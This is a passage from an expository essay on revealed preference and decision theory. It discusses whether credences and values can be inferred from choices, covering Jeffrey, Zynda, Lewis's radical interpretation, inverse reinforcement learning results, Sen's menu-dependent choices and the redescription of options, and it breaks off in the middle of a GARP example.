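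The husband's case suggests why. Someone could ask him to imagine that his wife had a one in four chance of survival, and to compare a bet that pays $100 if she lives with one that pays $100 if she dies. He would be indifferent, since ¼ × 1 equals ¾ × ⅓, and his indifference would show that the money is worth three times as much to him if she lives. But he doesn't believe that her chance is one in four, so he can't express this preference in a choice he now faces. If the doctors later gave her those odds, he could choose between the two bets, but an observer would have to assume that he believed the doctors.

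### Credence and value in Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory presents another obstacle besides state-dependent utility. In this theory, an agent's preferences do not uniquely determine her credences, even if the observer assumes her values are as simple as possible.

Suppose Dora ranks propositions about a parcel that may come early, on time or late. Her credences in these outcomes are ¼, ½ and ¼, and she values them at 1, 0 and −1. "Early or on time" then has a value of ⅓, the average of 1 and 0 weighted by her credences. Jeffrey sets the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has value 0.

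According to *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, the mathematicians Ethan Bolker and Kurt Gödel showed how to change an agent's credences C and values V without changing her preferences. Choose a number *k*. The new credence in any proposition X is

C′(X) = (1 + *k*V(X)) × C(X)

and its new value is

V′(X) = (1 + *k*) × V(X) / (1 + *k*V(X)).

With *k* = 0.5, Dora's credences in the three arrival times become ⅜, ½ and ⅛, and their values become 1, 0 and −3. For all the propositions about the parcel, the results are:

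| Proposition | C | V | C′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | ¼ | 1 | ⅜ | 1 |
| Early or on time | ¾ | ⅓ | ⅞ | 3/7 |
| On time | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Early or late | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Early, on time or late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On time or late | ¾ | −⅓ | ⅝ | −⅗ |
| Late | ¼ | −1 | ⅛ | −3 |

The propositions have the same order and the same ties on both accounts. This holds whenever 1 + *k*V(X) is positive for every proposition, because V′(X) then rises with V(X). Multiplying the two formulas together gives C′(X)V′(X) = (1 + *k*)C(X)V(X). We can therefore infer from her preferences how much credence and value amount to together, but not how much each contributes.

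On the original account, Dora thinks the parcel is as likely to be early as late. On the new account, she thinks it is three times as likely to be early as late, and she minds a late parcel much more. With *k* = −0.5, she thinks it is three times as likely to be late as early. So an observer who knows all her preferences may not even know which of two propositions she thinks is more likely.

Giving her bets to rank doesn't solve the problem, because in Jeffrey's theory a bet is another proposition and the same formulas apply to it. An observer could rule out every *k* except 0 if there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her, because any other *k* would then give some proposition a negative credence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that people have such unlimited values. They also point out that these values lead to trouble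 with the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every coin toss until one lands heads. If each doubling of the prize doubled its utility, playing the game would be worth more than any finite prize.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

Dora's credences add up to 1 on every account above. But Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that if an observer can change the rule that combines beliefs with values, the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability.

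Before the forecast, Ann has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in a dry day. Zynda's alternative multiplies each credence by 9 and adds 1, so her degree of belief is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for a dry day. Her degree of belief in a certainty is 10, although 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11. To evaluate an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by 1 less than her degree of belief and adds the results. Leaving the umbrella comes to 2.7 × 0 + 6.3 × 10 = 63. Taking it has a utility of 8 in any weather, so it comes to 2.7 × 8 + 6.3 × 8 = 72. These totals are 9 times the original expected utilities of 7 and 8, so she still takes the umbrella, and she would rank any other acts as before.

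This is a problem for philosophers who use representation theorems to argue that rational people have probabilistic credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability. They say that a rational person's preferences meet certain conditions, and that anyone whose preferences meet them has such credences. Zynda's example shows that the person may only be *representable* as having such credences. Meacham and Weisberg also conclude that the theorems can't justify probabilistic credences.

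The philosopher Alan Hájek replied, in what he called a "perhaps flat-footed" way, that probabilities are by definition numbers that meet the standard axioms. Zynda's numbers don't meet them, so on this view Zynda has described a real rival. Another response is that the rivalry is only apparent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the scale from 0 to 1 as a convention, since we could use other numbers for the strength of a belief.

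*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops this response by comparing credence with length. If we lay a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod end to end, we add their lengths to get 5 metres. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres. The rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get their combined length, 100,000. The rods are the same and only the arithmetic has changed. Physicists who adopted this scale would have to rewrite any law that mentions length, just as Zynda rewrites the expected utility rule when he changes the scale for belief.

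Zynda, by contrast, argued that if we count as real only what all the possible representations have in common, degree of belief becomes "a purely ordinal notion". The only fact about Ann's degrees of belief would then be which propositions she believes more strongly than others. The comparison with length is a good reason to resist this. The two scales for rods don't share the rule that lengths add up, but a 4-metre rod is still really twice as long as a 2-metre one.

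Dora's state-dependent utilities are more than a change of notation, even if Zynda's account is only that. A change of scale turns each old number into one new number. But the value of a dollar to Dora, which is 1 on the first account, becomes 3 in the rain and 1 on a dry day on the second. The two accounts therefore differ on what she cares about.

An account that gives the café customer a taste for risk is also a real rival. Suppose she is indifferent between lemonade, worth ½, and a bet that gives her tea, worth 1, if the tip jar holds an even number of coins, and milk, worth 0, if not. On one account, she has a credence of ½ that the number is even and follows the expected utility rule. On the other, her degree of belief is only ¼ that the number is even and ¼ that it is odd, but she weights the better prize by ½, the square root of her degree of belief that she will get it. If her degree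 of belief in every proposition on the second account is the square of her credence on the first, the two accounts imply the same preferences, but on the second she is less confident and more attracted to risk.

### Lewis's use of evidence and charity

An observer who can't choose between such accounts by looking at preferences could use other evidence, as the American philosopher David Lewis proposed in *Radical interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how his body moves and what light reaches his eyes, but knows nothing directly about his mind. He asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and desires.

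Lewis gave two main principles for attributing beliefs and desires. *Rationalisation* requires Karl's behaviour to have at least as much expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. *Charity* requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what he ought to. Lewis suggested that Karl's beliefs should be the ones he would reach by applying a method of reasoning we share with him to the evidence of his life. Karl's basic values should also be close to ours, so that differences between his desires and ours come mostly from differences in belief.

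Lewis later argued that Karl's behaviour and evidence would never be enough without some such limit on what he can believe and value. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs the argument with numbers, which we can apply to a friend of Karl's who has moved abroad. Suppose Karl will never hear of the friend again or be able to affect his life:

| How the friend is doing | Credence | Value | Alternative credence | Alternative value |
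|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospering | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Getting by | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Struggling | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |

On both accounts, Karl's credences in the three possibilities add up to 0.6, and the average value of those possibilities, weighted by credence, is 7. The two accounts agree about all other possibilities. Nothing Karl can do or see will distinguish the three possibilities, so only their total credence and average value affect his decisions. The accounts therefore predict the same behaviour, whatever evidence he receives. But on the first account he is hopeful and wishes his friend well, while on the second he is certain that his friend isn't prospering and would be sorry if his friend were.

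The principle of charity favours the first account, since most people wish their friends well and Karl has no evidence that his friend has failed. Lewis also used the principle to rule out desires that make no sense to us, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and strange habits of reasoning, such as expecting unexamined emeralds to be blue when every examined one has been green.

Lewis's argument doesn't contradict Savage's theorem. The acts Savage's agent ranks include a bet that gives her a prize if the distant friend is prospering. Karl can never take such a bet, because somebody would have to settle it, and the payment would be news of his friend. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* traces the apparent conflict to this difference in which acts Lewis and Savage allow.

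Evidence and charity also help with state-dependent utility. If Dora trusts a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, her credence in rain is probably ½, and we need not suppose that she values money more in the rain. The man whose wife is ill has been told that she has an even chance of surviving, so his credence is probably ½ too. But it is easy to understand why he would care less about money if she died, so an interpreter should reject Savage's convention in his case.

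### Can an interpreter get started?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that an interpreter like Lewis's could not succeed. They take the best argument for his approach to depend on a representation theorem, since an interpreter who starts with only physical facts could read preferences from behaviour and then use the theorem to work out beliefs and desires. The interpreter needs a theorem whose conditions ordinary people meet and whose result is a single account of their minds. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects:

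- **Underdetermination:** the preferences fit several incompatible accounts of what the person believes.
- **Inapplicability:** the conditions are too demanding for any actual person to come close to meeting them.
- **Inaccessibility:** the theorem uses preferences or beliefs that the interpreter could not discover from physical facts.

Jeffrey's theorem has the first defect. In one example, Karla wants a successful career and considers two propositions: that she will have one and it will snow in London that December, and that she will have one and it will snow in Copenhagen that December. She surely thinks one of these is more likely, but we can't tell which from her preferences, for the same reason as with Dora's parcel.

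Savage avoids this by imposing stronger conditions, but he needs constant acts that nobody could perform. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved a version of his theorem that needs only two constant acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one is too many. Suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. A constant act would have to bring about the same outcome whether the meteorite killed everyone or humanity survived for another 200,000 years.

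Two other repairs to Jeffrey's theory lead to the third defect. James Joyce added a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. This ranking determines her credences, but an interpreter can't work it out from her preferences. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning "if it's chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter could let her choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but not between the two conditionals.

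They also don't think the principle of charity can solve the problem. To judge what Karla should believe given her evidence, the interpreter has to know what that evidence is and what she believed before she received it, and these are already facts about her mind.

Elliott replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. The conditions in such theorems guarantee that a unique account exists, but a person can maximise expected utility without meeting them. Suppes's bread distributor, for example, had too few options to meet them. Lewis also did not require people to be perfectly rational. He thought our everyday understanding of people credits them with "a modicum of rationality", and that an interpreter should not make Karl out to be more rational than that.

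Elliott also rejects the first step, from choices to preferences. Suppose Karl is cycling and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. To find out how he ranks the last two, a revealed preference theorist asks what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But taking away that option would also change his beliefs. Karl would have to discover that he couldn't change lanes, and he might infer that the other cyclist couldn't either. He would then stop, although he now prefers carrying on to stopping.

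On Elliott's reading, Lewis looks instead at how Karl would behave after seeing and hearing different things. If Karl is afraid of clowns, the sight of a red nose and silly shoes would make him run. He has that disposition even if he never meets a clown. New evidence would move him from one possible state of mind to another, and an interpretation has to make sense of the whole network of states.

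This is also how Elliott answers the charge of circularity. The interpreter works out Karl's experiences, beliefs and desires together, from their physical causes and the bodily movements they produce, so there is no need to identify his evidence before his beliefs. For example, a state that round objects usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also usually produces the beliefs and behaviour we would expect of someone who has seen something round.

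Lewis also thought that what a state does in most people matters more than what it does in Karl. So if Karl is in a state that in other people is the belief that one is a fool, he has that belief, even if an interpreter who considered only Karl would never attribute it to him.

The trilemma is a strong objection to the idea that a theorem could derive an ordinary person's beliefs from her choices. Elliott agrees on this point, and in the 2021 paper he argues that choices settle even less than Lewis thought. What Karl does at a given moment shows at best which option he then ranks highest, and hardly any evidence would rule that option out without also telling him something else. The trilemma is weaker against a theory that also uses evidence, human nature and physical causes. But Lewis only sketched the principles of his theory, and he conjectured without proof that at most one interpretation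 would satisfy them perfectly. If more than one did, he said, some principles were still missing. Until someone writes them all down, nobody can check whether they single out one account of Karl.

### Agents who may not be maximising anything

Charity assumes that Karl is at least roughly rational. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a field of computer science, try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, partly so that machines can pursue those goals. People make systematic mistakes, so the researchers would like to infer those mistakes from the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate a person's mistakes from her goals.

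They divide an explanation of behaviour into a *reward function*, which gives the value of each thing the agent might do in each situation, and a *planner*, which is the way she turns rewards into actions. A *policy* is what she does in every situation. Suppose Ann's policy is to take an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain and to leave it at home otherwise. At least three explanations fit:

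| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| She does whatever best serves her goal | She wants to stay dry and not to carry an umbrella needlessly |
| She does whatever serves her goal worst | She wants to get wet, and to carry an umbrella on dry days |
| She follows the forecast, whatever her goal | She values nothing |

More observations won't help us choose between the explanations, because they all imply the same choice in every situation Ann could face. In fact, any reward function fits her policy if we pair it with a suitable planner.

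Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to choose the first row over the second, even though the second looks perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation needs only a few more symbols than the first, to reverse both the goal and the planner.

The third is even simpler. It consists of the shortest program that produces Ann's policy, plus an instruction to ignore the reward function, so it is at most slightly longer than the policy program alone. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because combining an explanation's planner and reward function produces the policy. An explanation on which Ann values nothing is therefore about as simple as possible. A true account of her would probably be longer, because it would contain information that her policy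 doesn't, such as which of her actions are mistakes.

We can predict Ann's behaviour equally well with any of these explanations, but to help her we need to know which is right, since on one we should offer her an umbrella and on another we should take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about how a person's behaviour relates to her values, and that these can't come from observing behaviour alone. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption, and so is Köszegi and Rabin's judgement that a man who bets on tails after six heads is making a mistake rather than acting on an unusual preference.

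In *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument may prove too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a similar argument could show that simplicity doesn't favour their division. Yet most people think simplicity is a good guide in physics. The parallel suggests that something is wrong with a measure of simplicity that ignores small differences in length, since the true explanation might be the shortest by a little. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is compatible with that, but it shows that perverse explanations are always close to the shortest, so an observer would be relying on a small difference that could change with the programming language.

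Rohin Shah and colleagues later tested how much an observer has to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), they trained a neural network to learn the planners of simulated agents with known biases, such as excessive concern for the present. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah's team needed more than the agents' behaviour. In one version they gave the network the agents' true rewards on some tasks, and in another they initially assumed that the agents were close to rational. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain.

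An observer who instead assumes a planner has to get it nearly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) found that a very mild error about the planner, such as one about how much the agent discounts the future, can lead to a very large error about what she values.

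## What must be assumed about the options and the choices?

Even if an observer knows that an agent always takes the option she ranks highest, he can't learn anything from her choices unless he knows what she was ranking. Revealed preference theorists assume that an option is the same thing on every menu, and that the observer can find out what the agent would choose from menus she has never faced. Both assumptions can fail even when the agent chooses sensibly.

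### The last apple

A dinner guest finds one apple in a fruit bowl and takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the bowl had also held a second apple, she would have taken the first. Her choices break the weak axiom, because she chooses taking nothing over the apple from one menu and the apple over taking nothing from the other. They also break alpha, because she stops choosing the apple when the second one is removed.

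Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used this kind of case to attack the idea that an observer can judge whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. He called that idea "essentially confused", because the observer also has to refer to something outside the choices, such as the agent's aims, values or norms. A guest who cared only about what she ate would seem muddled if she made the same two choices as the polite guest, yet an observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two guests apart.

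Sen still thought that the polite guest was maximising something. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* quotes him as writing that her ranking varies with the menu, but that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". This defends her rationality but doesn't help an observer much, because if every menu can have its own ranking, her choice from one menu implies nothing about her choice from another.

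In Sen's other well-known example, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. Then he mentions that they could also have cocaine, and she stays at home. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer orders fish when the waiter offers fish or steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also has frogs' legs and snails. He trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails.

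Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that these cases differ from the apple. Nobody can state the rule against taking the last apple without mentioning what else is in the bowl, so the menu is part of what the guest cares about. The woman who stays at home cares about her host's habits, which she could describe without mentioning any menu, and she uses the menu only as evidence of them.

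Expected utility theory can account for choices that change because the menu gives the agent evidence. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) observe in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that the things an agent chooses between are not the things she ranks. Suppose she is invited to tea, and she values tea with a host who doesn't use cocaine at 10, staying at home at 6, and tea with a host who does use it at 0. If her credence that the host doesn't use cocaine is 0.9, accepting has an expected utility of 9, so she goes. If he also offers her cocaine, her credence drops almost to 0, and she stays at home. Her ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed. An observer can explain both choices only if he knows what she learned from the menu.

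### Removing options and changing the rule

In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura keep the options as they are and change the menu. They remove whatever a norm forbids, then apply the usual axioms to what is left. When the bowl holds one apple, the only option left is to take nothing. When it holds two, all the options remain, since the guest may politely take either apple. A ranking that puts taking an apple above taking nothing now fits both choices, so the observer learns that she likes apples.

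This method assumes that the agent never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a guest who would leave the last pear but takes the last mango, because he loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He cares about manners, but they are one consideration among several.

Choices can break alpha even when no norm forbids any of the options. Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who considers how far a settlement leaves each side below the best it could have had. Suppose the possible settlements are worth (10, 0), (6, 6), (4, 8) and (0, 10) to the two sides. The arbitrator picks (6, 6), which leaves each side 4 below its best. Then (10, 0) becomes impossible, and the first side's best falls to 6. Keeping (6, 6) would now leave the first side with no shortfall and the second with a shortfall of 4, so the arbitrator switches to (4, 8), which leaves each side 2 short.

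Another approach keeps the options and the menus but changes the rule that connects the ranking to the choice. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner proposed such a rule in 1996. If several options tie for best, the agent takes any of them. If one option is uniquely best, she leaves it and takes the best of the rest. Someone who ranks apples above nothing and follows this rule takes nothing when there is only one apple, but takes an apple when there are two.

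The rule also fits a guest who likes cake but always takes the second-largest slice. She takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, and the smaller slice when offered any two of them. An observer who saw only her choices from pairs would find a complete and transitive ranking with the small slice at the top, the reverse of her tastes. If he also saw her choose from all three, he could tell that something was wrong, but he would need to know about her manners to explain it.

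Her choice also depends on how the host offers the slices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that when someone breaks alpha, choosing in stages can give a different result from choosing all at once. If the host first offers her the large slice and takes it away when she declines, she ends up with the small slice instead of the medium one she would choose if offered all three at once.

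### Redescribing the option

The most common reply to Sen is that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different options. The guest's choices are then consistent, because she ranks taking an apple when another remains above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple.

It is hard to know how much detail the description of an option should include. Schwarz points out that someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may prefer whatever is on the left. She might even care about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. If an observer includes every detail to avoid prejudging what she cares about, the same option never appears on two menus, and he can't compare any of her choices.

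Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that the axioms rule out no pattern of choice if the description of an option always includes the menu it comes from. We can then assign a utility of 1 to every option the agent chooses and 0 to every option she rejects. Since no option appears on more than one menu, these numbers never conflict, and she takes the highest-ranked options on every menu, even if she chooses by rolling dice.

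Their own framework covers everything between this extreme and ordinary revealed preference theory. For each option, the theorist decides which changes of menu make it a different option. If all that matters is whether a fruit is the last of its kind, then an apple from a bowl of three is the same option as an apple from a bowl of four. The axioms can still rule out some patterns of choice. Suppose the polite guest leaves the last apple when the bowl holds nothing else. If she then takes the last apple from a bowl that also holds plenty of pears, she breaks alpha even under the new descriptions, because removing the pears shouldn't make her reject the apple.

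Baccelli and Mongin (2021) argue in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that redescribing Sen's examples protects alpha only trivially. If the guest's options at the cake table include which slices she leaves for others, then the menu of two slices is no longer part of the menu of three, and alpha doesn't apply. They are right about that description, but they make the same complaint about describing the slices as "largest" and "second-largest", which seems mistaken. A redescription need not make alpha trivial if it uses features that recur across menus. Both of these options are on both menus, so if she takes the second-largest of three slices, alpha rules out her taking the largest of two.

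But to pick those features, the theorist has to know that the guest cares about manners and what her manners require. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore conclude that their framework supports Sen's argument. Bossert and Suzumura hoped for the "peaceful co-existence" of revealed preference theory and Sen's criticism, which is possible provided that the observer learns about the norms from a source other than the choices he is testing.

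### Limits on redescription

A theorist who allows some redescriptions and not others needs a principle for telling them apart. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines two principles that the philosopher John Broome proposed, using Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and he prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

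His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He then has four options in a line:

1. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

Once "home" is split into two options, the three pairs can't form a cycle, whatever he chooses. If anyone may split options like this whenever it is convenient, no choices can violate transitivity.

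Broome's *principle of individuation* allows the split only if the two outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Maurice therefore has four options and consistent preferences if it is rational to care about looking cowardly, but otherwise he has three options and his preferences are inconsistent. Broome's alternative, a *requirement of indifference*, lets Maurice list four options but requires him to rank the two ways of staying at home equally if nothing makes it rational to prefer one to the other. These are the first and last items in his ranking, so a tie between them would contradict the rest of it.

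Under either principle, transitivity constrains preferences again, but both principles depend on a judgement about what is worth caring about. In a passage that Mamou quotes, David Hume claimed that reason doesn't forbid someone to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Followers of Hume who think that preferences can be irrational only by conflicting with other preferences can't accept either of Broome's principles. Broome concluded that they can't criticise any pattern of preferences between options that a person could actually face.

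James Dreier tried to rescue the Humean view by asking whether Maurice prefers staying at home, when the alternative is Rome, to going mountaineering. If he does, because he cares about what he turns down, Dreier accepts splitting "staying at home" into two options. If Maurice just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, Dreier counts them as irrational. Mamou objects that this question can miss the source of someone's concern. His character Mauricette has the same circle of preferences because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome changes with the alternative, and home doesn't. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she needn't give the answer that Dreier's test requires.

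Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but that wouldn't help an observer who relies on choices. Maurice can say whether he would prefer mountaineering or "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", but he can't show this preference by choosing because no menu can offer both.

Mamou's own answer is that decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent. Decision theory does not determine whether that description is right, so a Humean can keep transitivity and leave descriptions to a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out. This separation is reasonable, but an economist inferring preferences from a list of purchases needs a description before that theory exists.

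Economists usually describe options as bundles of goods, such as two kilos of tea and one of coffee. This keeps the axioms testable, because the same bundle can appear on many menus. Schwarz objects that this assumes people care about nothing else, not even what they leave for others, and so often misrepresents their values. Goods may also be the wrong things to rank. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a buyer's choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she buys wood in winter and bricks in spring, her ranking of warmth and shelter may not have changed.

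The restriction does more harm in some settings than in others. In a supermarket with full shelves, hardly anyone worries about taking the last apple, and most people use sugar for much the same things from week to week. At a dinner party, describing the options only as bundles of goods leaves out much of what a guest is choosing.

### Choices that nobody has faced

Economists and philosophers who measure utilities from choices need far more choices than anyone makes. If "she prefers tea to milk" meant only that she had once picked tea over milk, most pairs of options would be unranked, violating completeness, which requires every pair to be ranked. So they appeal to dispositions, meaning what a person would choose if offered a given pair.

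Offering an option can change an agent's beliefs, just as taking one away would have changed those of Karl the cyclist. Suppose the café customer is allergic to nuts, and her credence that today's cake is nut-free is 0.2. She values a nut-free cake at 10, tea at 6 and a cake with nuts at 0. The cake has an expected utility of 2, so she now prefers tea. But the waiter knows about her allergy. If he offered her the cake or a tea, she would take this as a sign that the cake was safe. Her credence would rise to 0.9 and the cake's expected utility to 9, so she would choose the cake. She is therefore disposed to choose the cake over tea even though she now prefers tea.

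*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more extreme case. Suppose someone wants peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. To measure how much she wants each, von Neumann's method might have her choose between peace in Syria and a lottery with a one in four chance of peace and a three in four chance of being able to play. Ramsey's might use a gamble that brings peace if the number of stars is even and the ability to play if it is odd. If she thought she really faced such a choice, her beliefs about the world would have to be very different from her actual ones, because she would have to believe, from the offer alone, that either there will be peace or she will be able to play the piano.

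This matters because peace could come about in many ways, and its value to her depends on how likely she thinks a fair treaty is, compared with a brutal victory. If a stranger could deliver peace on request, she would have to reconsider what sort of peace it would be. But if she cares only about a drink's taste, and knows how it tastes, news about the world doesn't change its value to her. The method is therefore safest for outcomes that already include everything the agent cares about. It is hardest to apply to the large, uncertain outcomes that people often care about most.

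The textbook concludes that "preference" has at least two senses. It can mean what the agent would choose if she faced the choice, or how she ranks the options now, given her present beliefs and desires. Von Neumann and Ramsey showed at best how to get from a ranking in the second sense to utilities and credences. Inferring that ranking from choices requires the further assumption that being offered the options would not change the agent's relevant beliefs. This is plausible for a customer reading a café's usual menu, who learns nothing from finding tea on it.

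Rubinstein and Salant mention preferences that are even further from any choice. Someone can prefer spring to autumn, or have views about what to do if he became emperor of Rome. An observer could ask him about these preferences, but would then be relying on his words rather than his choices.

### Changes, ties and oversights

To compare two choices, an observer has to assume that the agent's values stayed the same between them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the example of a diner who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and the reverse in cold weather. An observer who ignored the weather would think the diner had contradicted himself, but one who recorded it could treat soup on a cold day as a separate option and look for consistency within each kind of day. The observer can't do this for every change, because including the date in the description would again stop any option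 from recurring. If a customer drinks coffee until March and tea from then on, an observer can't tell from the record whether she broke the weak axiom or changed her taste.

An observer also can't tell from a single choice whether the agent strictly prefers that option or likes another equally well. If the observer reads every order as a strict preference, a customer who likes tea and coffee equally will seem to contradict herself when she orders tea one day and coffee the next. A choice function avoids this by listing both drinks, but nobody sees her take both at once. Rubinstein and Salant interpret such a list as the options she would choose under various circumstances that the model leaves out.

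One of those circumstances is the order of the options. Suppose a customer reads down the board and takes the first drink she finds satisfactory. If tea and coffee are both satisfactory, she takes whichever comes first. An observer who records the order can work this out, and Rubinstein and Salant think he has no reason to ignore it. They study people for whom splitting a list into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Each of these people has a ranking and settles ties by always taking either the first or the last of the tied options.

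Recording the order doesn't remove the need for interpretation. In another of their examples, an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A without reading either, because he likes to take the top one. He was choosing between two positions in a pile, but the observer mistakes this for a choice between two people. Reversing the pile would show that position matters, but not whether the employer was breaking a tie or had never considered the candidates.

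An agent can also fail to notice an option. If the customer doesn't see lemonade at the bottom of the board, an observer can't infer from her order of tea how she ranks the two. She is choosing from fewer options than the observer thinks, and economists have built models of limited attention to allow for this.

### Having to choose

A forced choice lets an observer rank two options even if the agent has made no judgement between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who can't say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend. She may be able to reach an answer by thinking harder. She may be able to settle on any of several answers, none of which she already holds. Or she may have no way to compare the two losses. In all three cases, an observer would see her pick one if she were forced to choose.

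Treating such picks as preferences can make a sensible person look irrational. Suppose the traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Brussels can't compare either city with Korea. When she has to choose, she picks Brussels over Korea, but Korea over Amsterdam. The observer would infer that she prefers Amsterdam to Brussels, Brussels to Korea and Korea to Amsterdam. These preferences form a cycle, but she actually holds only the first.

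The traveller's real ranking is incomplete but not circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person's preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that she could fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The traveller's preferences meet this requirement, since she could rank Korea above both cities, between them or below them. According to Osmani, Sen likewise argued that a rational person may choose an option that is merely no worse than any other.

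If the observer offers her the same pairs many times, he may find that she sometimes takes Korea and sometimes the city, whichever city it is. This would be evidence against a tie, because if Korea were exactly as good as Brussels, she should choose Amsterdam, which she likes better than Brussels, over Korea every time. But she might also be careless, or her mood might change from day to day, and either would produce similar choices.

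### Which assumptions can more data relax?

More data would help most with ties, oversights and changes in value. An observer can find many of the ties by offering the same menu repeatedly, reordering it and adding small bonuses. He can estimate which options a shopper noticed by tracking what she looks at. If he records the weather and the date, he can see whether her reversals follow a pattern. He has to assume some stability to interpret any of this, but he can check that assumption against further choices.

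He can also study offers that she expects to receive, since these change her beliefs less. No such offers exist for the piano and peace in Syria, so he has to judge what she would learn from the offer or accept what she tells him about her ranking.

Observing more choices can't by itself settle what counts as the same option, or whether a forced pick expresses a judgement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that when choices break an axiom, the observer can conclude only that at least one of two hypotheses is false: that his descriptions of the options capture what the agent cares about, or that she chooses consistently given what she cares about. He can run another test to find out which is false, but he has to describe the options in that test too. To decide whether the guest who left the apple was being polite or choosing inconsistently, he needs some view about her reasons for leaving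 it.

He can get evidence about those reasons by asking her, or from what he knows of local manners, but he can never be sure that he has thought of everything she might care about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore recommend the conditional verdict that her choices are incoherent if his description of the options is correct and complete. They also reject the assumption that every apparent inconsistency has a good reason behind it, because people are sometimes confused.

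## How well does a single utility function fit behaviour?

GARP tests a list of purchases for cycles in the preferences they reveal. A shopper fails whether she contradicts herself once by a few cents or buys at random every week, so economists also measure how close her choices come to fitting a utility function, and how easily someone choosing at random could have passed. Choices may not fit because the person was careless, used more than one ranking, or overlooked some of the options.

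### Scoring a contradiction

Suppose a shopper spends 5 dollars on tea and coffee on each of two days. As before, (1, 2) stands for one kilo of tea and two of coffee.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Friday | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

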